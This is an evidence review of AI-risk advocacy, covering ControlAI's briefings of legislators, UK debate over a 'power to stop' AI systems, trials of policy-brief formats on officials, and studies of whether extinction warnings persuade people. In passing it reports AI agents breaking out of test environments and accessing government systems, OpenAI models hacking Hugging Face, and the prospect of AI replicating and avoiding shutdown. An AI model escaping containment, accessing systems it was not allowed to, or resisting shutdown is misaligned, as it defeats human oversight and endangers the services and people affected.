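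On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He also said he would consider how the cybersecurity bill that Sobel had tried to amend could better protect essential services. This overlaps with the amendment, but setting up a response team does not create a legal power to shut systems down. Such a power also had support outside the campaign. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of a "power to stop" among ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. The committee cited AI agents that had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

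On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the day should mark "the start of a new conversation about AI". He quoted a letter, received the day before, in which the AI Security Institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham gave this short letter from the government's own experts as his reason for acting. ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office, but before he took the job. The campaign may have made MPs more receptive to the warning, though the summer's hacks surely had too.

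### Briefings in Washington, Ottawa and Berlin

In May and June 2023, Akash, who then worked with the Center for AI Safety and now posts as Orpheus, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. He described them in a dialogue with another forum user (Akash and hath, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*). He got most of the meetings by emailing technology policy staff he didn't know. He expected them to laugh at the idea of extinction, but many found it plausible and were grateful for someone who would answer basic questions.

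Very few planned to do anything about it. A common response was that they were glad somebody else was working on the problem. About 10% of offices said their member was very interested and might introduce or help with legislation. Akash counted about four staff members, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to advance a bill. He thought most of the trip's value came from finding them.

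Staff often asked whether he had draft legislation, and he didn't. He was working on a response to a government consultation on AI accountability that ran to more than 20 pages, and he later wished he had made it much shorter. Halfway through the trip, he started bringing a one-page summary. Other advocates have since prepared similar handouts. Torres's *Congressional Briefing Printouts* offers a four-page document to leave with an office. It resembles a policy brief but is written to accompany a conversation, and it includes the extinction statement, quotations from company heads, polls, recent incidents and a policy proposal.

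| Briefings | Who gave them | Whom they met | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, May–June 2023 | Akash | Congressional staff, in 50–70 meetings | About four strong allies and introductions to two members |
| UK, to May 2026 | About three ControlAI staff | Mostly parliamentarians, in more than 160 meetings | 125 supporters and an amendment |
| Canada, about nine months | One ControlAI employee | 100 lawmakers | Parliamentary hearings on superintelligence |
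| US, about nine months from mid-2025 | Just over one full-time ControlAI post | 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 offices | No published count of supporters |

The success rates are hard to compare because signing a statement takes much less effort than working on a bill. Roughly 6–8% of Akash's meetings produced a strong ally, while about half of ControlAI's briefings produced a signature. A stricter measure for Britain would count only Sobel and the 11 co-sponsors of his amendment. Even if all 12 supported the campaign, they would be only about a quarter of the MPs who had signed. The audiences also differed, since an aide in Congress can't sign for a member, while British parliamentarians with little or no staff often come to the meeting themselves.

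ControlAI's work elsewhere is more recent. Andrea reported that its one employee in Canada and one in Germany had together briefed more than 100 lawmakers by March 2026. Two people from ControlAI testified at the Canadian hearings. In the United States, ControlAI has asked Congress for a global prohibition since mid-2025. On 3 September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar first announced their ban (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The briefings had begun by then, but the *Statement on Superintelligence* and the summer's incidents also preceded the announcement, so the idea need not have come from ControlAI.

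### Did the briefings change anyone's mind?

Nearly all the figures on ControlAI's results come from the group or its allies. Lgonza and a co-author wrote the most detailed assessment, and they declare a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found.

In a comparison with eight other British campaigns, ControlAI's was among the fastest, recruiting about 94 parliamentarians a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, recruited 87 in its first year, but all of them were MPs, while ControlAI recruited about 35 MPs a year. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, a climate campaign, gathered 412 MPs' signatures and led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, though it had far more staff than ControlAI and about 200,000 people writing letters.

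A bigger problem is that parliamentarians chose whether to accept a meeting. lgonza counts about 1,400 of them. Suppose 140 already leaned towards the campaign's view, and half of those accepted an invitation, compared with only 7% of the others. ControlAI would then have briefed about 158 people, including 70 sympathisers. If every sympathiser signed and the briefings changed nobody's mind, the campaign would still report a success rate of 44%, close to the actual figure.

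These numbers are invented, and the truth is probably less extreme, because most of the people García Martínez met knew too little about AI to have a firm opinion. But someone who already distrusted technology companies might have needed little persuasion. Even then, the briefing could have turned a private inclination into a public signature. The evidence that ControlAI changed beliefs is much weaker than the evidence that it caused signatures, which is fairly good because few parliamentarians would have signed its statement if nobody had asked them.

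Parliamentarians are polite, so what they say in a meeting is weak evidence of their interest. García Martínez and Akash warn that nobody will tell a visitor the meeting was a waste of time, so they look for actions, such as an introduction to a colleague or an offer to host an event. These are better signs of interest, but they can't show what the person would have done without the meeting.

lgonza concedes that some parliamentarians might have reached similar views anyway, but argues that ControlAI must have been the major contributor because so many legislators had spoken out about extinction only in Britain. That is some evidence, but Britain had also hosted the Bletchley summit and set up the first AI Safety Institute. Some speakers needed no introduction to the subject either. The peer who asked for the three measures in January had first raised such concerns in Parliament as a hereditary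 peer in their twenties.

ControlAI could have run a better test with little extra effort, because it was contacting parliamentarians it didn't know. It could have drawn up a list and chosen at random whom to invite first, much as researchers do in randomised trials of contact with officials. Comparing everyone it invited early, including those who declined a meeting, with everyone still waiting would have avoided self-selection. ControlAI could then have checked Hansard, the record of what members say in Parliament, to see whether the first group raised superintelligence more often.

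## What do experiments with officials show about format?

Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial that sends policymakers the same argument about catastrophic AI risk in different formats. In the closest study, a 2021 email experiment, US state legislators responded to stories about AI roughly as often as to expert information. Trials on health, education and tax policy have changed what officials believed and sometimes what they did, but differences between versions of a brief were mostly small or uncertain. None of the best-known trials compared a one-page document with a long report.

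There is little evidence, even outside AI. *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers*, a 2016 review, found six completed trials among 11,733 references. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a new format on the public rather than officials, having people write stories with AI about their own lives under different policies.

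### Stories and facts in a legislator's inbox

For the 2021 experiment, Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to send each of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States one of six emails, chosen at random (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some emails told a story, for example about growing competition with China or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others gave neutral information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only some background on the think tank. Every email also invited the legislator to a webinar.

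Legislators who received a story were 30% more likely to click on the material or sign up for the webinar than those who received the background email. This is a relative increase, so if 10% of those who received the background email had responded, 13% of those who received a story would have. Expert information did about as well as a story. Whether an email stressed economic competition or ethics also made little difference.

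These are effects on attention, one of the four steps on the scale of policy uptake. A click shows that someone in the office, possibly an aide, was curious. The stories also described past or ongoing events, whereas *AI 2027* forecasts future ones. Because every message was an email, the experiment cannot show whether legislators would have preferred a one-sentence statement or a report.

Ross Brownson and colleagues also compared stories with data in a 2011 trial on breast cancer screening. They wrote two policy briefs built around a story and two built around data. One brief in each pair used state figures and the other used local figures. The 291 state legislators, legislative staff and executive officials in the trial each rated one brief. All three groups found the briefs clear and credible, with average ratings of 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5. Staff said they were most likely to use the story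 brief with state figures, while legislators preferred the data brief with state figures.

That result is only weak evidence that an advocate should send the aide a story and the member a table. The 291 participants were divided among three groups and four briefs, so each combination had about 24 people. The difference between briefs was statistically significant for staff (p = 0.041) and just missed the usual threshold of 0.05 for legislators (p = 0.058). The trial also measured only what people said they would do with a brief.

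Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) tested stories on state legislators in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* and concluded that stories can also undermine support for early childcare policies. One possible explanation is that a vivid story gives a sceptical reader something specific to object to.

Experiments that compare formats can easily mix up the effects of format and content. *Communicating Program Outcomes to Encourage Policymaker Support for Evidence-Based State Tobacco Control* compares a brief about saving lives, which includes stories of young people, with a brief about saving money, which has figures and no stories. If officials prefer one, the reason could be its argument or its use of stories or figures. *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, a 2024 trial on obesity, avoids much of this problem by comparing an ordinary brief with one that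 presents risks more clearly, one that tells a story and one that does both, but it doesn't test any format other than a brief.

### What a brief does to beliefs

*What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?* (Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues, 2012), the most detailed trial of policy briefs, tested whether an expert's name makes a brief more persuasive. The researchers invited more than 75,000 people on international development mailing lists and recruited 807. One group received a three-page brief on whether farming programmes improve children's nutrition. A second group received the same brief plus an opinion piece by Lawrence Haddad, a well-known researcher in the field. A third received the same opinion piece credited to an unnamed research fellow. A control group received a brief on another subject.

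The brief mainly influenced people who had no opinion yet. One programme it covered was biofortification, the breeding of crops to contain more nutrients. In all three groups, the share of readers with an opinion on the strength of the evidence for biofortification rose by 23 to 27 percentage points more than in the control group. The differences between versions were small enough to be due to chance.

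Readers who already had an opinion changed their views much less. On a scale from 1 (weak) to 4 (very strong), they lowered their average rating of that evidence from 2.7 to 2.4. Those who formed their first opinion after reading the brief rated the evidence 1.9, closer to the 1 that the researchers thought it deserved. Readers who had believed most strongly in the programmes rated the brief more favourably than others did, but mostly kept their original views. An official who praises a document may therefore not have been persuaded by it, which fits what lobbyists report about polite meetings.

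Haddad's name did help the brief to spread. Readers of his version were more likely to say they would send it to someone else, and both opinion pieces made readers more likely to say they would tell someone the message. A week later, readers of Haddad's version still reported more sharing, apparently because they had found it more convincing. This is the closest any of these trials comes to testing the effect of signatures on an open letter, and it suggests that a respected name may do more to spread a message than to change minds. But the result may not apply to a statement about extinction signed by Geoffrey Hinton, which is very different from a nutrition brief with one name on it.

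The study has serious weaknesses. Most of the readers worked for aid organisations and charities, and only some were officials. Of the 807 readers, 412 answered the first follow-up survey and 233 were left after three months. With about 100 readers per version, Beynon and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so they could have missed a moderate advantage for one version. They also relied on readers' own accounts of what they had done. *A policy brief is a piece of paper*, published by On Think Tanks, argues that the study isn't robust enough to establish whether, why or when briefs work. A brief is usually one part of a larger effort, often something to leave behind after a meeting.

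Officials change their minds when they see research, at least for a while. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues gave 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors, the results of studies on early childhood programmes. On average, the officials moved their estimates a little under a third of the way towards the study's result, though about a quarter did not move at all. Large studies moved estimates further than small ones. The officials were also willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see a result, so lack of interest in research was not the main obstacle.

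*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports less encouraging results from experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. At the start, policymakers expected more from development programmes than researchers did, and were more certain, despite knowing less about them. Participants gave more weight to good news than to bad, and paid little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how uncertain an estimate is. Hjort and colleagues did not find the same preference for good news among Brazilian officials, so it may depend on the setting. For AI forecasts, the neglect of uncertainty is the bigger concern, because forecasters often put much of their effort into estimating the range.

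One experiment favours adding text. Nakajima found that research had large and lasting effects on US education officials' beliefs only when it came with a brief, accessible explanation of how the researchers had produced the evidence. This supports adding a paragraph or two of explanation, which could fit in an open letter or a good summary, but it isn't evidence for writing a long report.

### From a changed belief to a changed policy

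Hjort and colleagues also ran the best trial of whether officials act on their beliefs. In 2016 they chose 881 of 1,818 Brazilian mayors at random and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local presenter explained what studies had found, answered questions and handed out a printed brief. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent such reminders.

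About 38% of the invited mayors attended. They tended to be younger and better educated, so comparing them directly with everyone else would have been misleading. Instead, the researchers compared all the invited municipalities with all the others, then scaled up the difference to account for the mayors who stayed away. They estimated that attending raised the chance of sending reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 31.7%. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. Averaged over everyone invited, the gain was about 4 points.

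The session also made mayors' estimates of the letters' effect more accurate, along with those of their tax officials, most of whom had presumably not attended. But the trial can't show that the evidence was what persuaded the mayors. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked as well. They did not test this, though it is the most important comparison for anyone choosing between a statement and a report.

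Adam Zelizer briefed about 75 US state legislators in person, as he explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and picked four at random for each legislator. He then compared legislators' support for the bills he had briefed them on with their support for the others, and found that the briefings changed their positions. Because he chose the bills at random, the result can't be due to legislators choosing subjects they already liked, which is the main doubt about ControlAI's figures. However, he was working for a caucus of the legislature, so the legislators had reason to trust him.

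*Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, by Crowley, Scott and colleagues, reports a trial in the US Congress that built relationships rather than only sending documents. The trial matched researchers with legislators' offices to work on child and family policy. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that staff in a pilot with ten offices made 79 requests for briefs, speakers and analysis. The full trial randomised 96 offices, according to *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* in Issues in Science and Technology. Offices that received the help later introduced about 23% more bills that used research language than the control group did. The help therefore affected formal proposals, though a bill can mention research without following it, and most bills never pass. The offices received meetings, documents and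 continuing contact together, so the trial does not show which of them helped.

Officials often don't act on strong evidence, even when it comes from their own city. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 US cities had run with a specialist team between 2015 and 2019. Each trial tested a small change to a letter or email, such as simpler wording on a demand for an unpaid fine. The cities later adopted only 27% of the changes, including 30% of those that had clearly worked and 25% of those that seemed to have made things worse.

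The best predictor of whether a city kept the change was whether it already sent the letter or email. Cities kept the change in 14 of 21 cases (67%) when they did, and in 6 of 52 (12%) when the trial had required a new communication. Researchers and members of such specialist teams had expected a gap of 11 percentage points. DellaVigna and colleagues blame organisational inertia, because changing a sentence in an existing letter is easy, but sending a new one takes extra staff and time. City employees said it would help most if their leaders made adoption a priority, and they rated stronger evidence among the least useful kinds of help.

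Nobody randomised which communications already existed, so other differences may explain part of the gap. But the gap remained in comparisons within the same city, and commissioned reports on AI followed a similar pattern, doing better when a suitable bill was already progressing through the legislature.

| Study | Participants | What varied | Attention or intention | Belief | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
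| Schiff and Schiff | About 7,300 US state legislators | Story, expert information or background | Story 30% above background, about level with expert information | Not measured | Not measured |
| Brownson and colleagues | 291 US state policymakers | Story or data, state or local figures | Staff preferred a story, legislators data | Not measured | Not measured |
| Beynon and colleagues | 807 readers in development | Brief alone, or with an opinion piece by a named or unnamed expert | More sharing with a named expert | More opinions formed; no clear difference between versions | Self-reports only |
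| Hjort and colleagues | 1,818 Brazilian mayors | Invitation to a research session | 38% attended | More accurate | Up 10 points among those who attended |
| Crowley and colleagues | 96 congressional offices | Matching with researchers | Greater value placed on research | Not a main outcome | About 23% more bills using research language |
| DellaVigna and colleagues | 73 trials in 30 US cities | Existing or new communication (not randomised) | Not measured | Not measured | 67% against 12% |

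Only one trial in the table both compared versions of a document and measured beliefs, and it found no clear difference between the versions. In the trials that changed what officials did, the officials had contact with a person.

### Unread reports and the reader who matters

Many official reports have few readers. In 2014 the World Bank economists Doerte Doemeland and James Trevino studied downloads and citations of the bank's policy reports. More than 31% had never been downloaded, and only about 13% had been downloaded at least 250 times. Almost 87% had never been cited. In August 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told member states that the UN Secretariat had produced 1,100 reports the previous year. The top 5% were each downloaded more than 5,500 times, but one in five had fewer than 1,000 downloads, and he pointed out that downloading a report doesn't mean reading it.

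The World Bank study doesn't show that long documents are useless, although campaigners sometimes cite such figures as proof that they are. It had no group of short documents for comparison, and the bank's more expensive and complex reports tended to attract more downloads. That isn't evidence that length helps either, because the bank may have spent more on subjects that already interested people.

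Download counts are a poor measure of influence. About half of the bank's reports were meant to inform public debate, and many of the others were for a particular government. A finance ministry could receive a report by email and change its budget as a result, even if nobody downloaded it. A report on AI with 50,000 downloads might have gone mainly to students, journalists and people who already worked on AI safety.

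Legislators also get much of their information from people who read on their behalf. *Comparison of Research Framing Preferences and Information Use of State Legislators* (Morshed, Dodson and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 265 US state legislators and 77 advocates working on cancer control, and the advocates said they sought and used information more often. An advocate who reads a report and explains it to thirty legislators is counted only once in the download figures. A person who drafts a bill is also counted once, but can matter more than thousands of other readers, as with whoever copied the California experts' wording into SB 53.

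A low number of readers is not a sign of success, because most reports that few people read have little influence. Requests for meetings and questions from committee staff are better signs of influence than download counts.

### How far the results apply to AI risk

Hjort and colleagues warn that their result may not extend even to other effective policies if they are expensive, technically demanding or politically sensitive, and restrictions on AI are all three. A law to restrict frontier AI would impose large costs on powerful companies, and it would need the votes of many legislators, who also hear from those companies. Tax reminders, by contrast, are cheap, and a mayor can order them without anyone else's approval. Researchers had measured their effect in several countries, and hardly anybody campaigns against them.

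The Brazilian mayors learned that reminders had raised tax compliance by about 12%, but no one can give a legislator a comparable figure for how much an audit requirement reduces the risk of extinction. The case rests instead on forecasts, laboratory tests and incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024) found that policymakers would accept a programme with a 5.4-point smaller effect on school enrolment if a local expert recommended it, and a 6.4-point smaller effect if the study came from their own country. No country has local data on extinction, but a government can have its own experts. If the preference for local experts carries over to AI, British ministers would give more weight to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute than to an equally good report from California.

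Party loyalty could weaken the effects further. An analysis of 25 years of US policy documents, described by The Journalist's Resource, found that Democratic and Republican congressional committees cite largely different research, as do think tanks on each side. State AI policy looked bipartisan at first, but *How new issues become polarized* uses a survey of 129 state legislators to examine whether that will last. A finding from a trial on breast cancer screening may hold for AI only as long as AI is not a partisan issue.

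The findings on attention are the most likely to apply to AI risk, because opening an email takes the same effort whatever the subject, and Schiff and Schiff tested AI itself. But their experiment took place a year before ChatGPT, when few legislators had used such a system. The finding that people without an opinion are easiest to influence is also likely to hold, because Beynon and colleagues observed it for beliefs, before anyone had to pay for a policy. If it holds, a brief about AI risk would have had its largest effect on officials in about 2023. By late 2026 many had heard the argument repeatedly and taken a side.

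The results on adoption are the hardest to apply. A warning that persuades a minister could still fail because no department has the staff or legal power to act on it. DellaVigna and colleagues found this problem even with letters about unpaid fines, where nobody objected and the evidence came from the city itself. A proposal for a new AI regulator would presumably face more of it. The 12% figure describes emails and letters, so it can't be used to estimate the chance that a government creates such a regulator. For AI, it is evidence only that advocates may do better by attaching a measure to a bill or agency that already exists.

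### A trial of format itself

A research group could test format directly on US state legislators, because there are enough of them and they vote on real AI bills. It would write four versions of one warning, all from the same authors, with the same claim that people could lose control of advanced AI and the same request to co-sponsor a bill for independent audits of frontier AI developers:

- a statement of two sentences, containing only the claim and the request
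- a one-page letter, which adds the reasons
- a short scenario, which turns those reasons into a dated story
- a report of 100 pages with the letter as its first page

Comparing the letter with the report would be especially informative because both groups would see the same first page. Any difference would come from the other 99 pages, including the impression of effort they give to someone who never reads them. If the organisers wanted famous signatories such as Hinton, they would have to put the same names on all four versions. Otherwise they would be testing the signatories' reputations as well as the format.

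The researchers would email each legislator one version, chosen at random, with the same subject line and a note of the document's length. As in the Brazilian trial, they would include everyone they had contacted in the comparison, even people who opened nothing.

The number of legislators limits what such a trial could detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between response rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

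*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. If 10% of legislators respond to one version and 13% to another, *n* is about 1,770. Four groups of that size come to 7,080, just under the number of state legislators in the country. In Congress, with 535 offices split into two groups, the better version would have to raise the rate from 10% to about 18% or 19% before a trial could reliably detect it.

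The outcomes should follow the four steps of policy uptake as far as possible. Clicks and requests for a meeting would measure attention. For public statements, researchers could search speeches and social media posts. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) already reports a trial on whether state legislators use research in public. Lists of co-sponsors would show support for a formal proposal and, unlike a survey, would cover every legislator. A separate team could ask all the groups about their beliefs three months later, although many legislators would not reply. The researchers should also record which states already had an audit bill under discussion. If the report did better than the statement only in those states, that would suggest officials use detail mainly once they have a bill to put it in.

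Legislators talk to each other, so someone who received the statement might hear about the report from a colleague. Assigning whole states to one version would reduce this problem but make the trial much less precise. With about 146 legislators per state, even if the correlation between responses within a state were only 0.02, 7,300 legislators would provide about as much information as 1,900 independent ones. Researchers would probably do better to randomise individuals and ask them afterwards whether they had seen another version.

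Even a well-run trial would be too small to detect an effect on the few readers who go on to draft a law. Suppose that 2 in 1,000 legislators who receive the statement introduce a bill because of it, compared with 5 in 1,000 who receive the report. The report would then be two and a half times as effective at the step that matters most, but detecting the difference would take about 6,100 legislators in each group, or 12,200 in total, far more than the country has. Researchers would instead have to trace the origins of the few bills that did appear through drafts and emails.

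## Do warnings of catastrophe persuade readers, or cost their authors credibility?

About 59% of American adults agreed with the 22-word extinction statement in June 2023, but in January 2026 AI ranked only 29th among 39 issues for US voters. In most experiments, arguments about AI risk changed people's estimates of the danger by a few percentage points, and sceptical forecasters who debated the risk for eight weeks hardly changed theirs. There is very little direct evidence on whether such warnings make their authors less credible. Studies of climate advocacy and of a journal's political endorsement suggest that the loss of credibility depends on what the author asks for and which side the reader is on.

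### Wide agreement, little urgency

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,407 US adults in the week the Center for AI Safety published its statement and adjusted the results to represent the US adult population. It estimated that 26% disagreed with the statement and 12% were neutral. Other groups have answered differently. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the same statement in a July 2023 poll, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

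Agreement with the statement did not mean people were worried. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 68% said they worried only a little or not at all about AI's effects on their daily lives. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 26%, but a minority with very high estimates pulled it up. The median was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. An official who quoted only the average would misrepresent public opinion.

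In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 36% of those who disagreed said that other problems, especially climate change, mattered more, and 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. The statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which may prompt the first objection by leading readers to rank AI against dangers they already know.

AI's low ranking in 2026 comes from a survey of 8,559 people by the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026), which also found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, accused the firm of leading with the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, while burying an almost even split between optimists and pessimists. It also objected that the firm had tested a political advertisement claiming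 that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure with no credible basis. That is a good reason to distrust the advertisement's measured effect, but it doesn't affect the ranking of issues.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century and tracks how many name AI without prompting, counting answers such as "robots". About 7% of Americans did so in its early surveys. The share later reached 24% in a survey of 300 people (*24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*) and 34% after the summer of 2026 (*34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*). If the latest survey was the same size, the margin of error on the ten-point rise is about seven points, so the increase is probably real but its size is uncertain.

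### Arguments, endorsements and incidents

The Observatory also ran some of the earliest tests of media items. In 2023 it showed Americans and Dutch people articles and videos about AI and extinction, including one of Elon Musk's warnings. The Observatory's *Paper Summary* reports that awareness rose but support for military involvement in AI development did not. The study questioned all participants before and after they saw this kind of material, with no control group. People who have just watched a video about AI and extinction are likely to mention AI when asked what could cause extinction, even if the video did not convince them. A follow-up, the Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, tested more items and added a measure of concern from 0 to 10.

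Results also depend on how researchers ask about change. In a pilot by Wilson, 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after spending an average of three minutes on educational material, but people asked directly whether something affected them may say yes to be helpful.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a stricter test, though its organisers call it "small and scrappy". They asked 500 Americans how likely very advanced AI was to lead to human extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed each person one of eleven short arguments, and asked again. The second time, 65% gave the same answer, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

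One of the eleven arguments was a decoy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. Campaigners who ask a focus group which message sounds convincing may therefore choose one that does little to change people's minds.

The appeal to expert opinion did worst. It cited experts as putting a substantial probability on extinction, such as 5%, but participants' own estimates averaged 24%. One reader of the results suggested that some people may have lowered their answers towards the experts' figure. If so, an estimate that experts find alarming can reassure members of the public who had guessed higher. The extinction statement avoids this problem because it gives no number.

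Counterarguments had a larger effect than the arguments. When AI Impacts printed objections under each argument in an early round, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. The sample was small, but the result is relevant to legislators because they usually hear a warning and also hear from someone who disputes it.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which subjects people find compelling, rather than which arguments. They surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk had the lowest average score. Messages about concrete risks also did better than appeals to consensus or vivid storytelling.

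Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that extinction is a poor theme for mobilising the public, and offer three psychological explanations: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The experiment did not test these explanations, and it did not measure whether anyone signed a petition or called a representative. The method also scores messages only relative to one another, so a message could come last and still persuade people.

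A real incident may make AI risk seem less remote. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious held focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to rate messages as they heard them. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In the second round, the firm replaced those warnings with the story of the OpenAI models that had hacked Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard about. It reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no scores or number of participants. It also changed other parts of the script, including an argument that AI makes people dumber, so the incident may not account for the whole effect.

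The participants supported the policies Engagious tested, such as incident reports and a kill switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. An advocate who wants one of those measures may not need to persuade voters that AI could kill everyone, but a ban on superintelligence is harder to justify to voters who don't believe that.

Longer explanations have been tested less. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by about 50 minutes of discussion and audience questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. Kestin and Soares report that the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered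 them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

The gain among newcomers resembles what Beynon and colleagues found with policy briefs, which mainly influenced people without an opinion. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, there was no control group, and the speaker co-wrote the study. The moderator also raised counterarguments, so length was not the only difference between the event and the AI Impacts polls.

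### What AI researchers and forecasters thought

AI researchers are an important audience because officials ask them whether a warning is serious. For *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (2022), Gates and Burns showed introductory readings and talks to 28 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked each item, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred technical material by people in their own field, and rated a series of posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt highest. They liked the more philosophical pieces by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith least. In written comments, they asked for empirical evidence and complained about speculation and an emphasis on fear.

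A commenter on the study pointed out that Steinhardt's posts may have done well partly because they say little about existential risk. Researchers can enjoy an essay and agree with all of it without becoming more worried about extinction, and Gates and Burns did not measure changes in belief. Gates's own talk was among the materials and ranked near the top.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) measured the beliefs of 111 people with expertise in AI before and after they read one of four randomly assigned texts: an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, a piece by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay on dangerous technologies, or a Wired article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly overall, but Field found no statistically significant difference between the texts. Participants responded best to Russell's piece. One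 respondent dismissed a reading as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

This is one of the few randomised comparisons that include a well-known AI warning, but it was too small to support firm conclusions. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, a simple comparison of final answers would reliably detect only a gap of about one point or more on the five-point scale. About 10% of the people Field contacted took part. They read an excerpt, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the full 165-page text.

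The longest exchange of arguments took place in April and May 2023, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. For eight weeks, participants read background material, wrote forecasts and debated online and by video. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, each group could summarise the other's arguments well by the end.

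| Study | Participants | Exposure | Change in estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 500 members of the US public | One short argument | Average up about 1.3% |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a Harvard event | About an hour | Average up from 50.5% to 56.9% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 11 sceptics | Eight weeks | Median up from 0.10% to 0.12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 11 worried participants | Eight weeks | Median down from 25% to 20% |

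The worried group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times as high at the end. Many participants said the debate was not why they changed their estimates. Misunderstanding and lack of time therefore explain little of the disagreement. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, while the worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been disastrous for others. A longer report would not obviously resolve this disagreement. However, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, compared with 40% in the worried group.

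Events might persuade the sceptics more than arguments do. The sceptics said they would revise their forecasts if a body such as METR found that AI systems could replicate on their own and avoid shutdown. This fits the reaction of the Engagious focus groups to the Hugging Face breach, although a breach differs from a system that nobody can switch off. The institute could learn a lot by asking the same 22 people for new forecasts after the summer of 2026.

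### The objection that extinction is a distraction

Some critics object to extinction warnings even when they persuade, because attention to a future catastrophe may come at the expense of people AI is already harming. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this argument about the pause letter in March 2023. They agreed that misinformation, labour and safety were serious concerns, but thought the letter focused on a speculative version of each. It warned of floods of propaganda and the loss of all jobs, for example, when people were already relying on inaccurate AI output and companies were gaining power over workers. They also thought that treating AI as something to contain, like a nuclear weapon, would make the real problems harder to solve.

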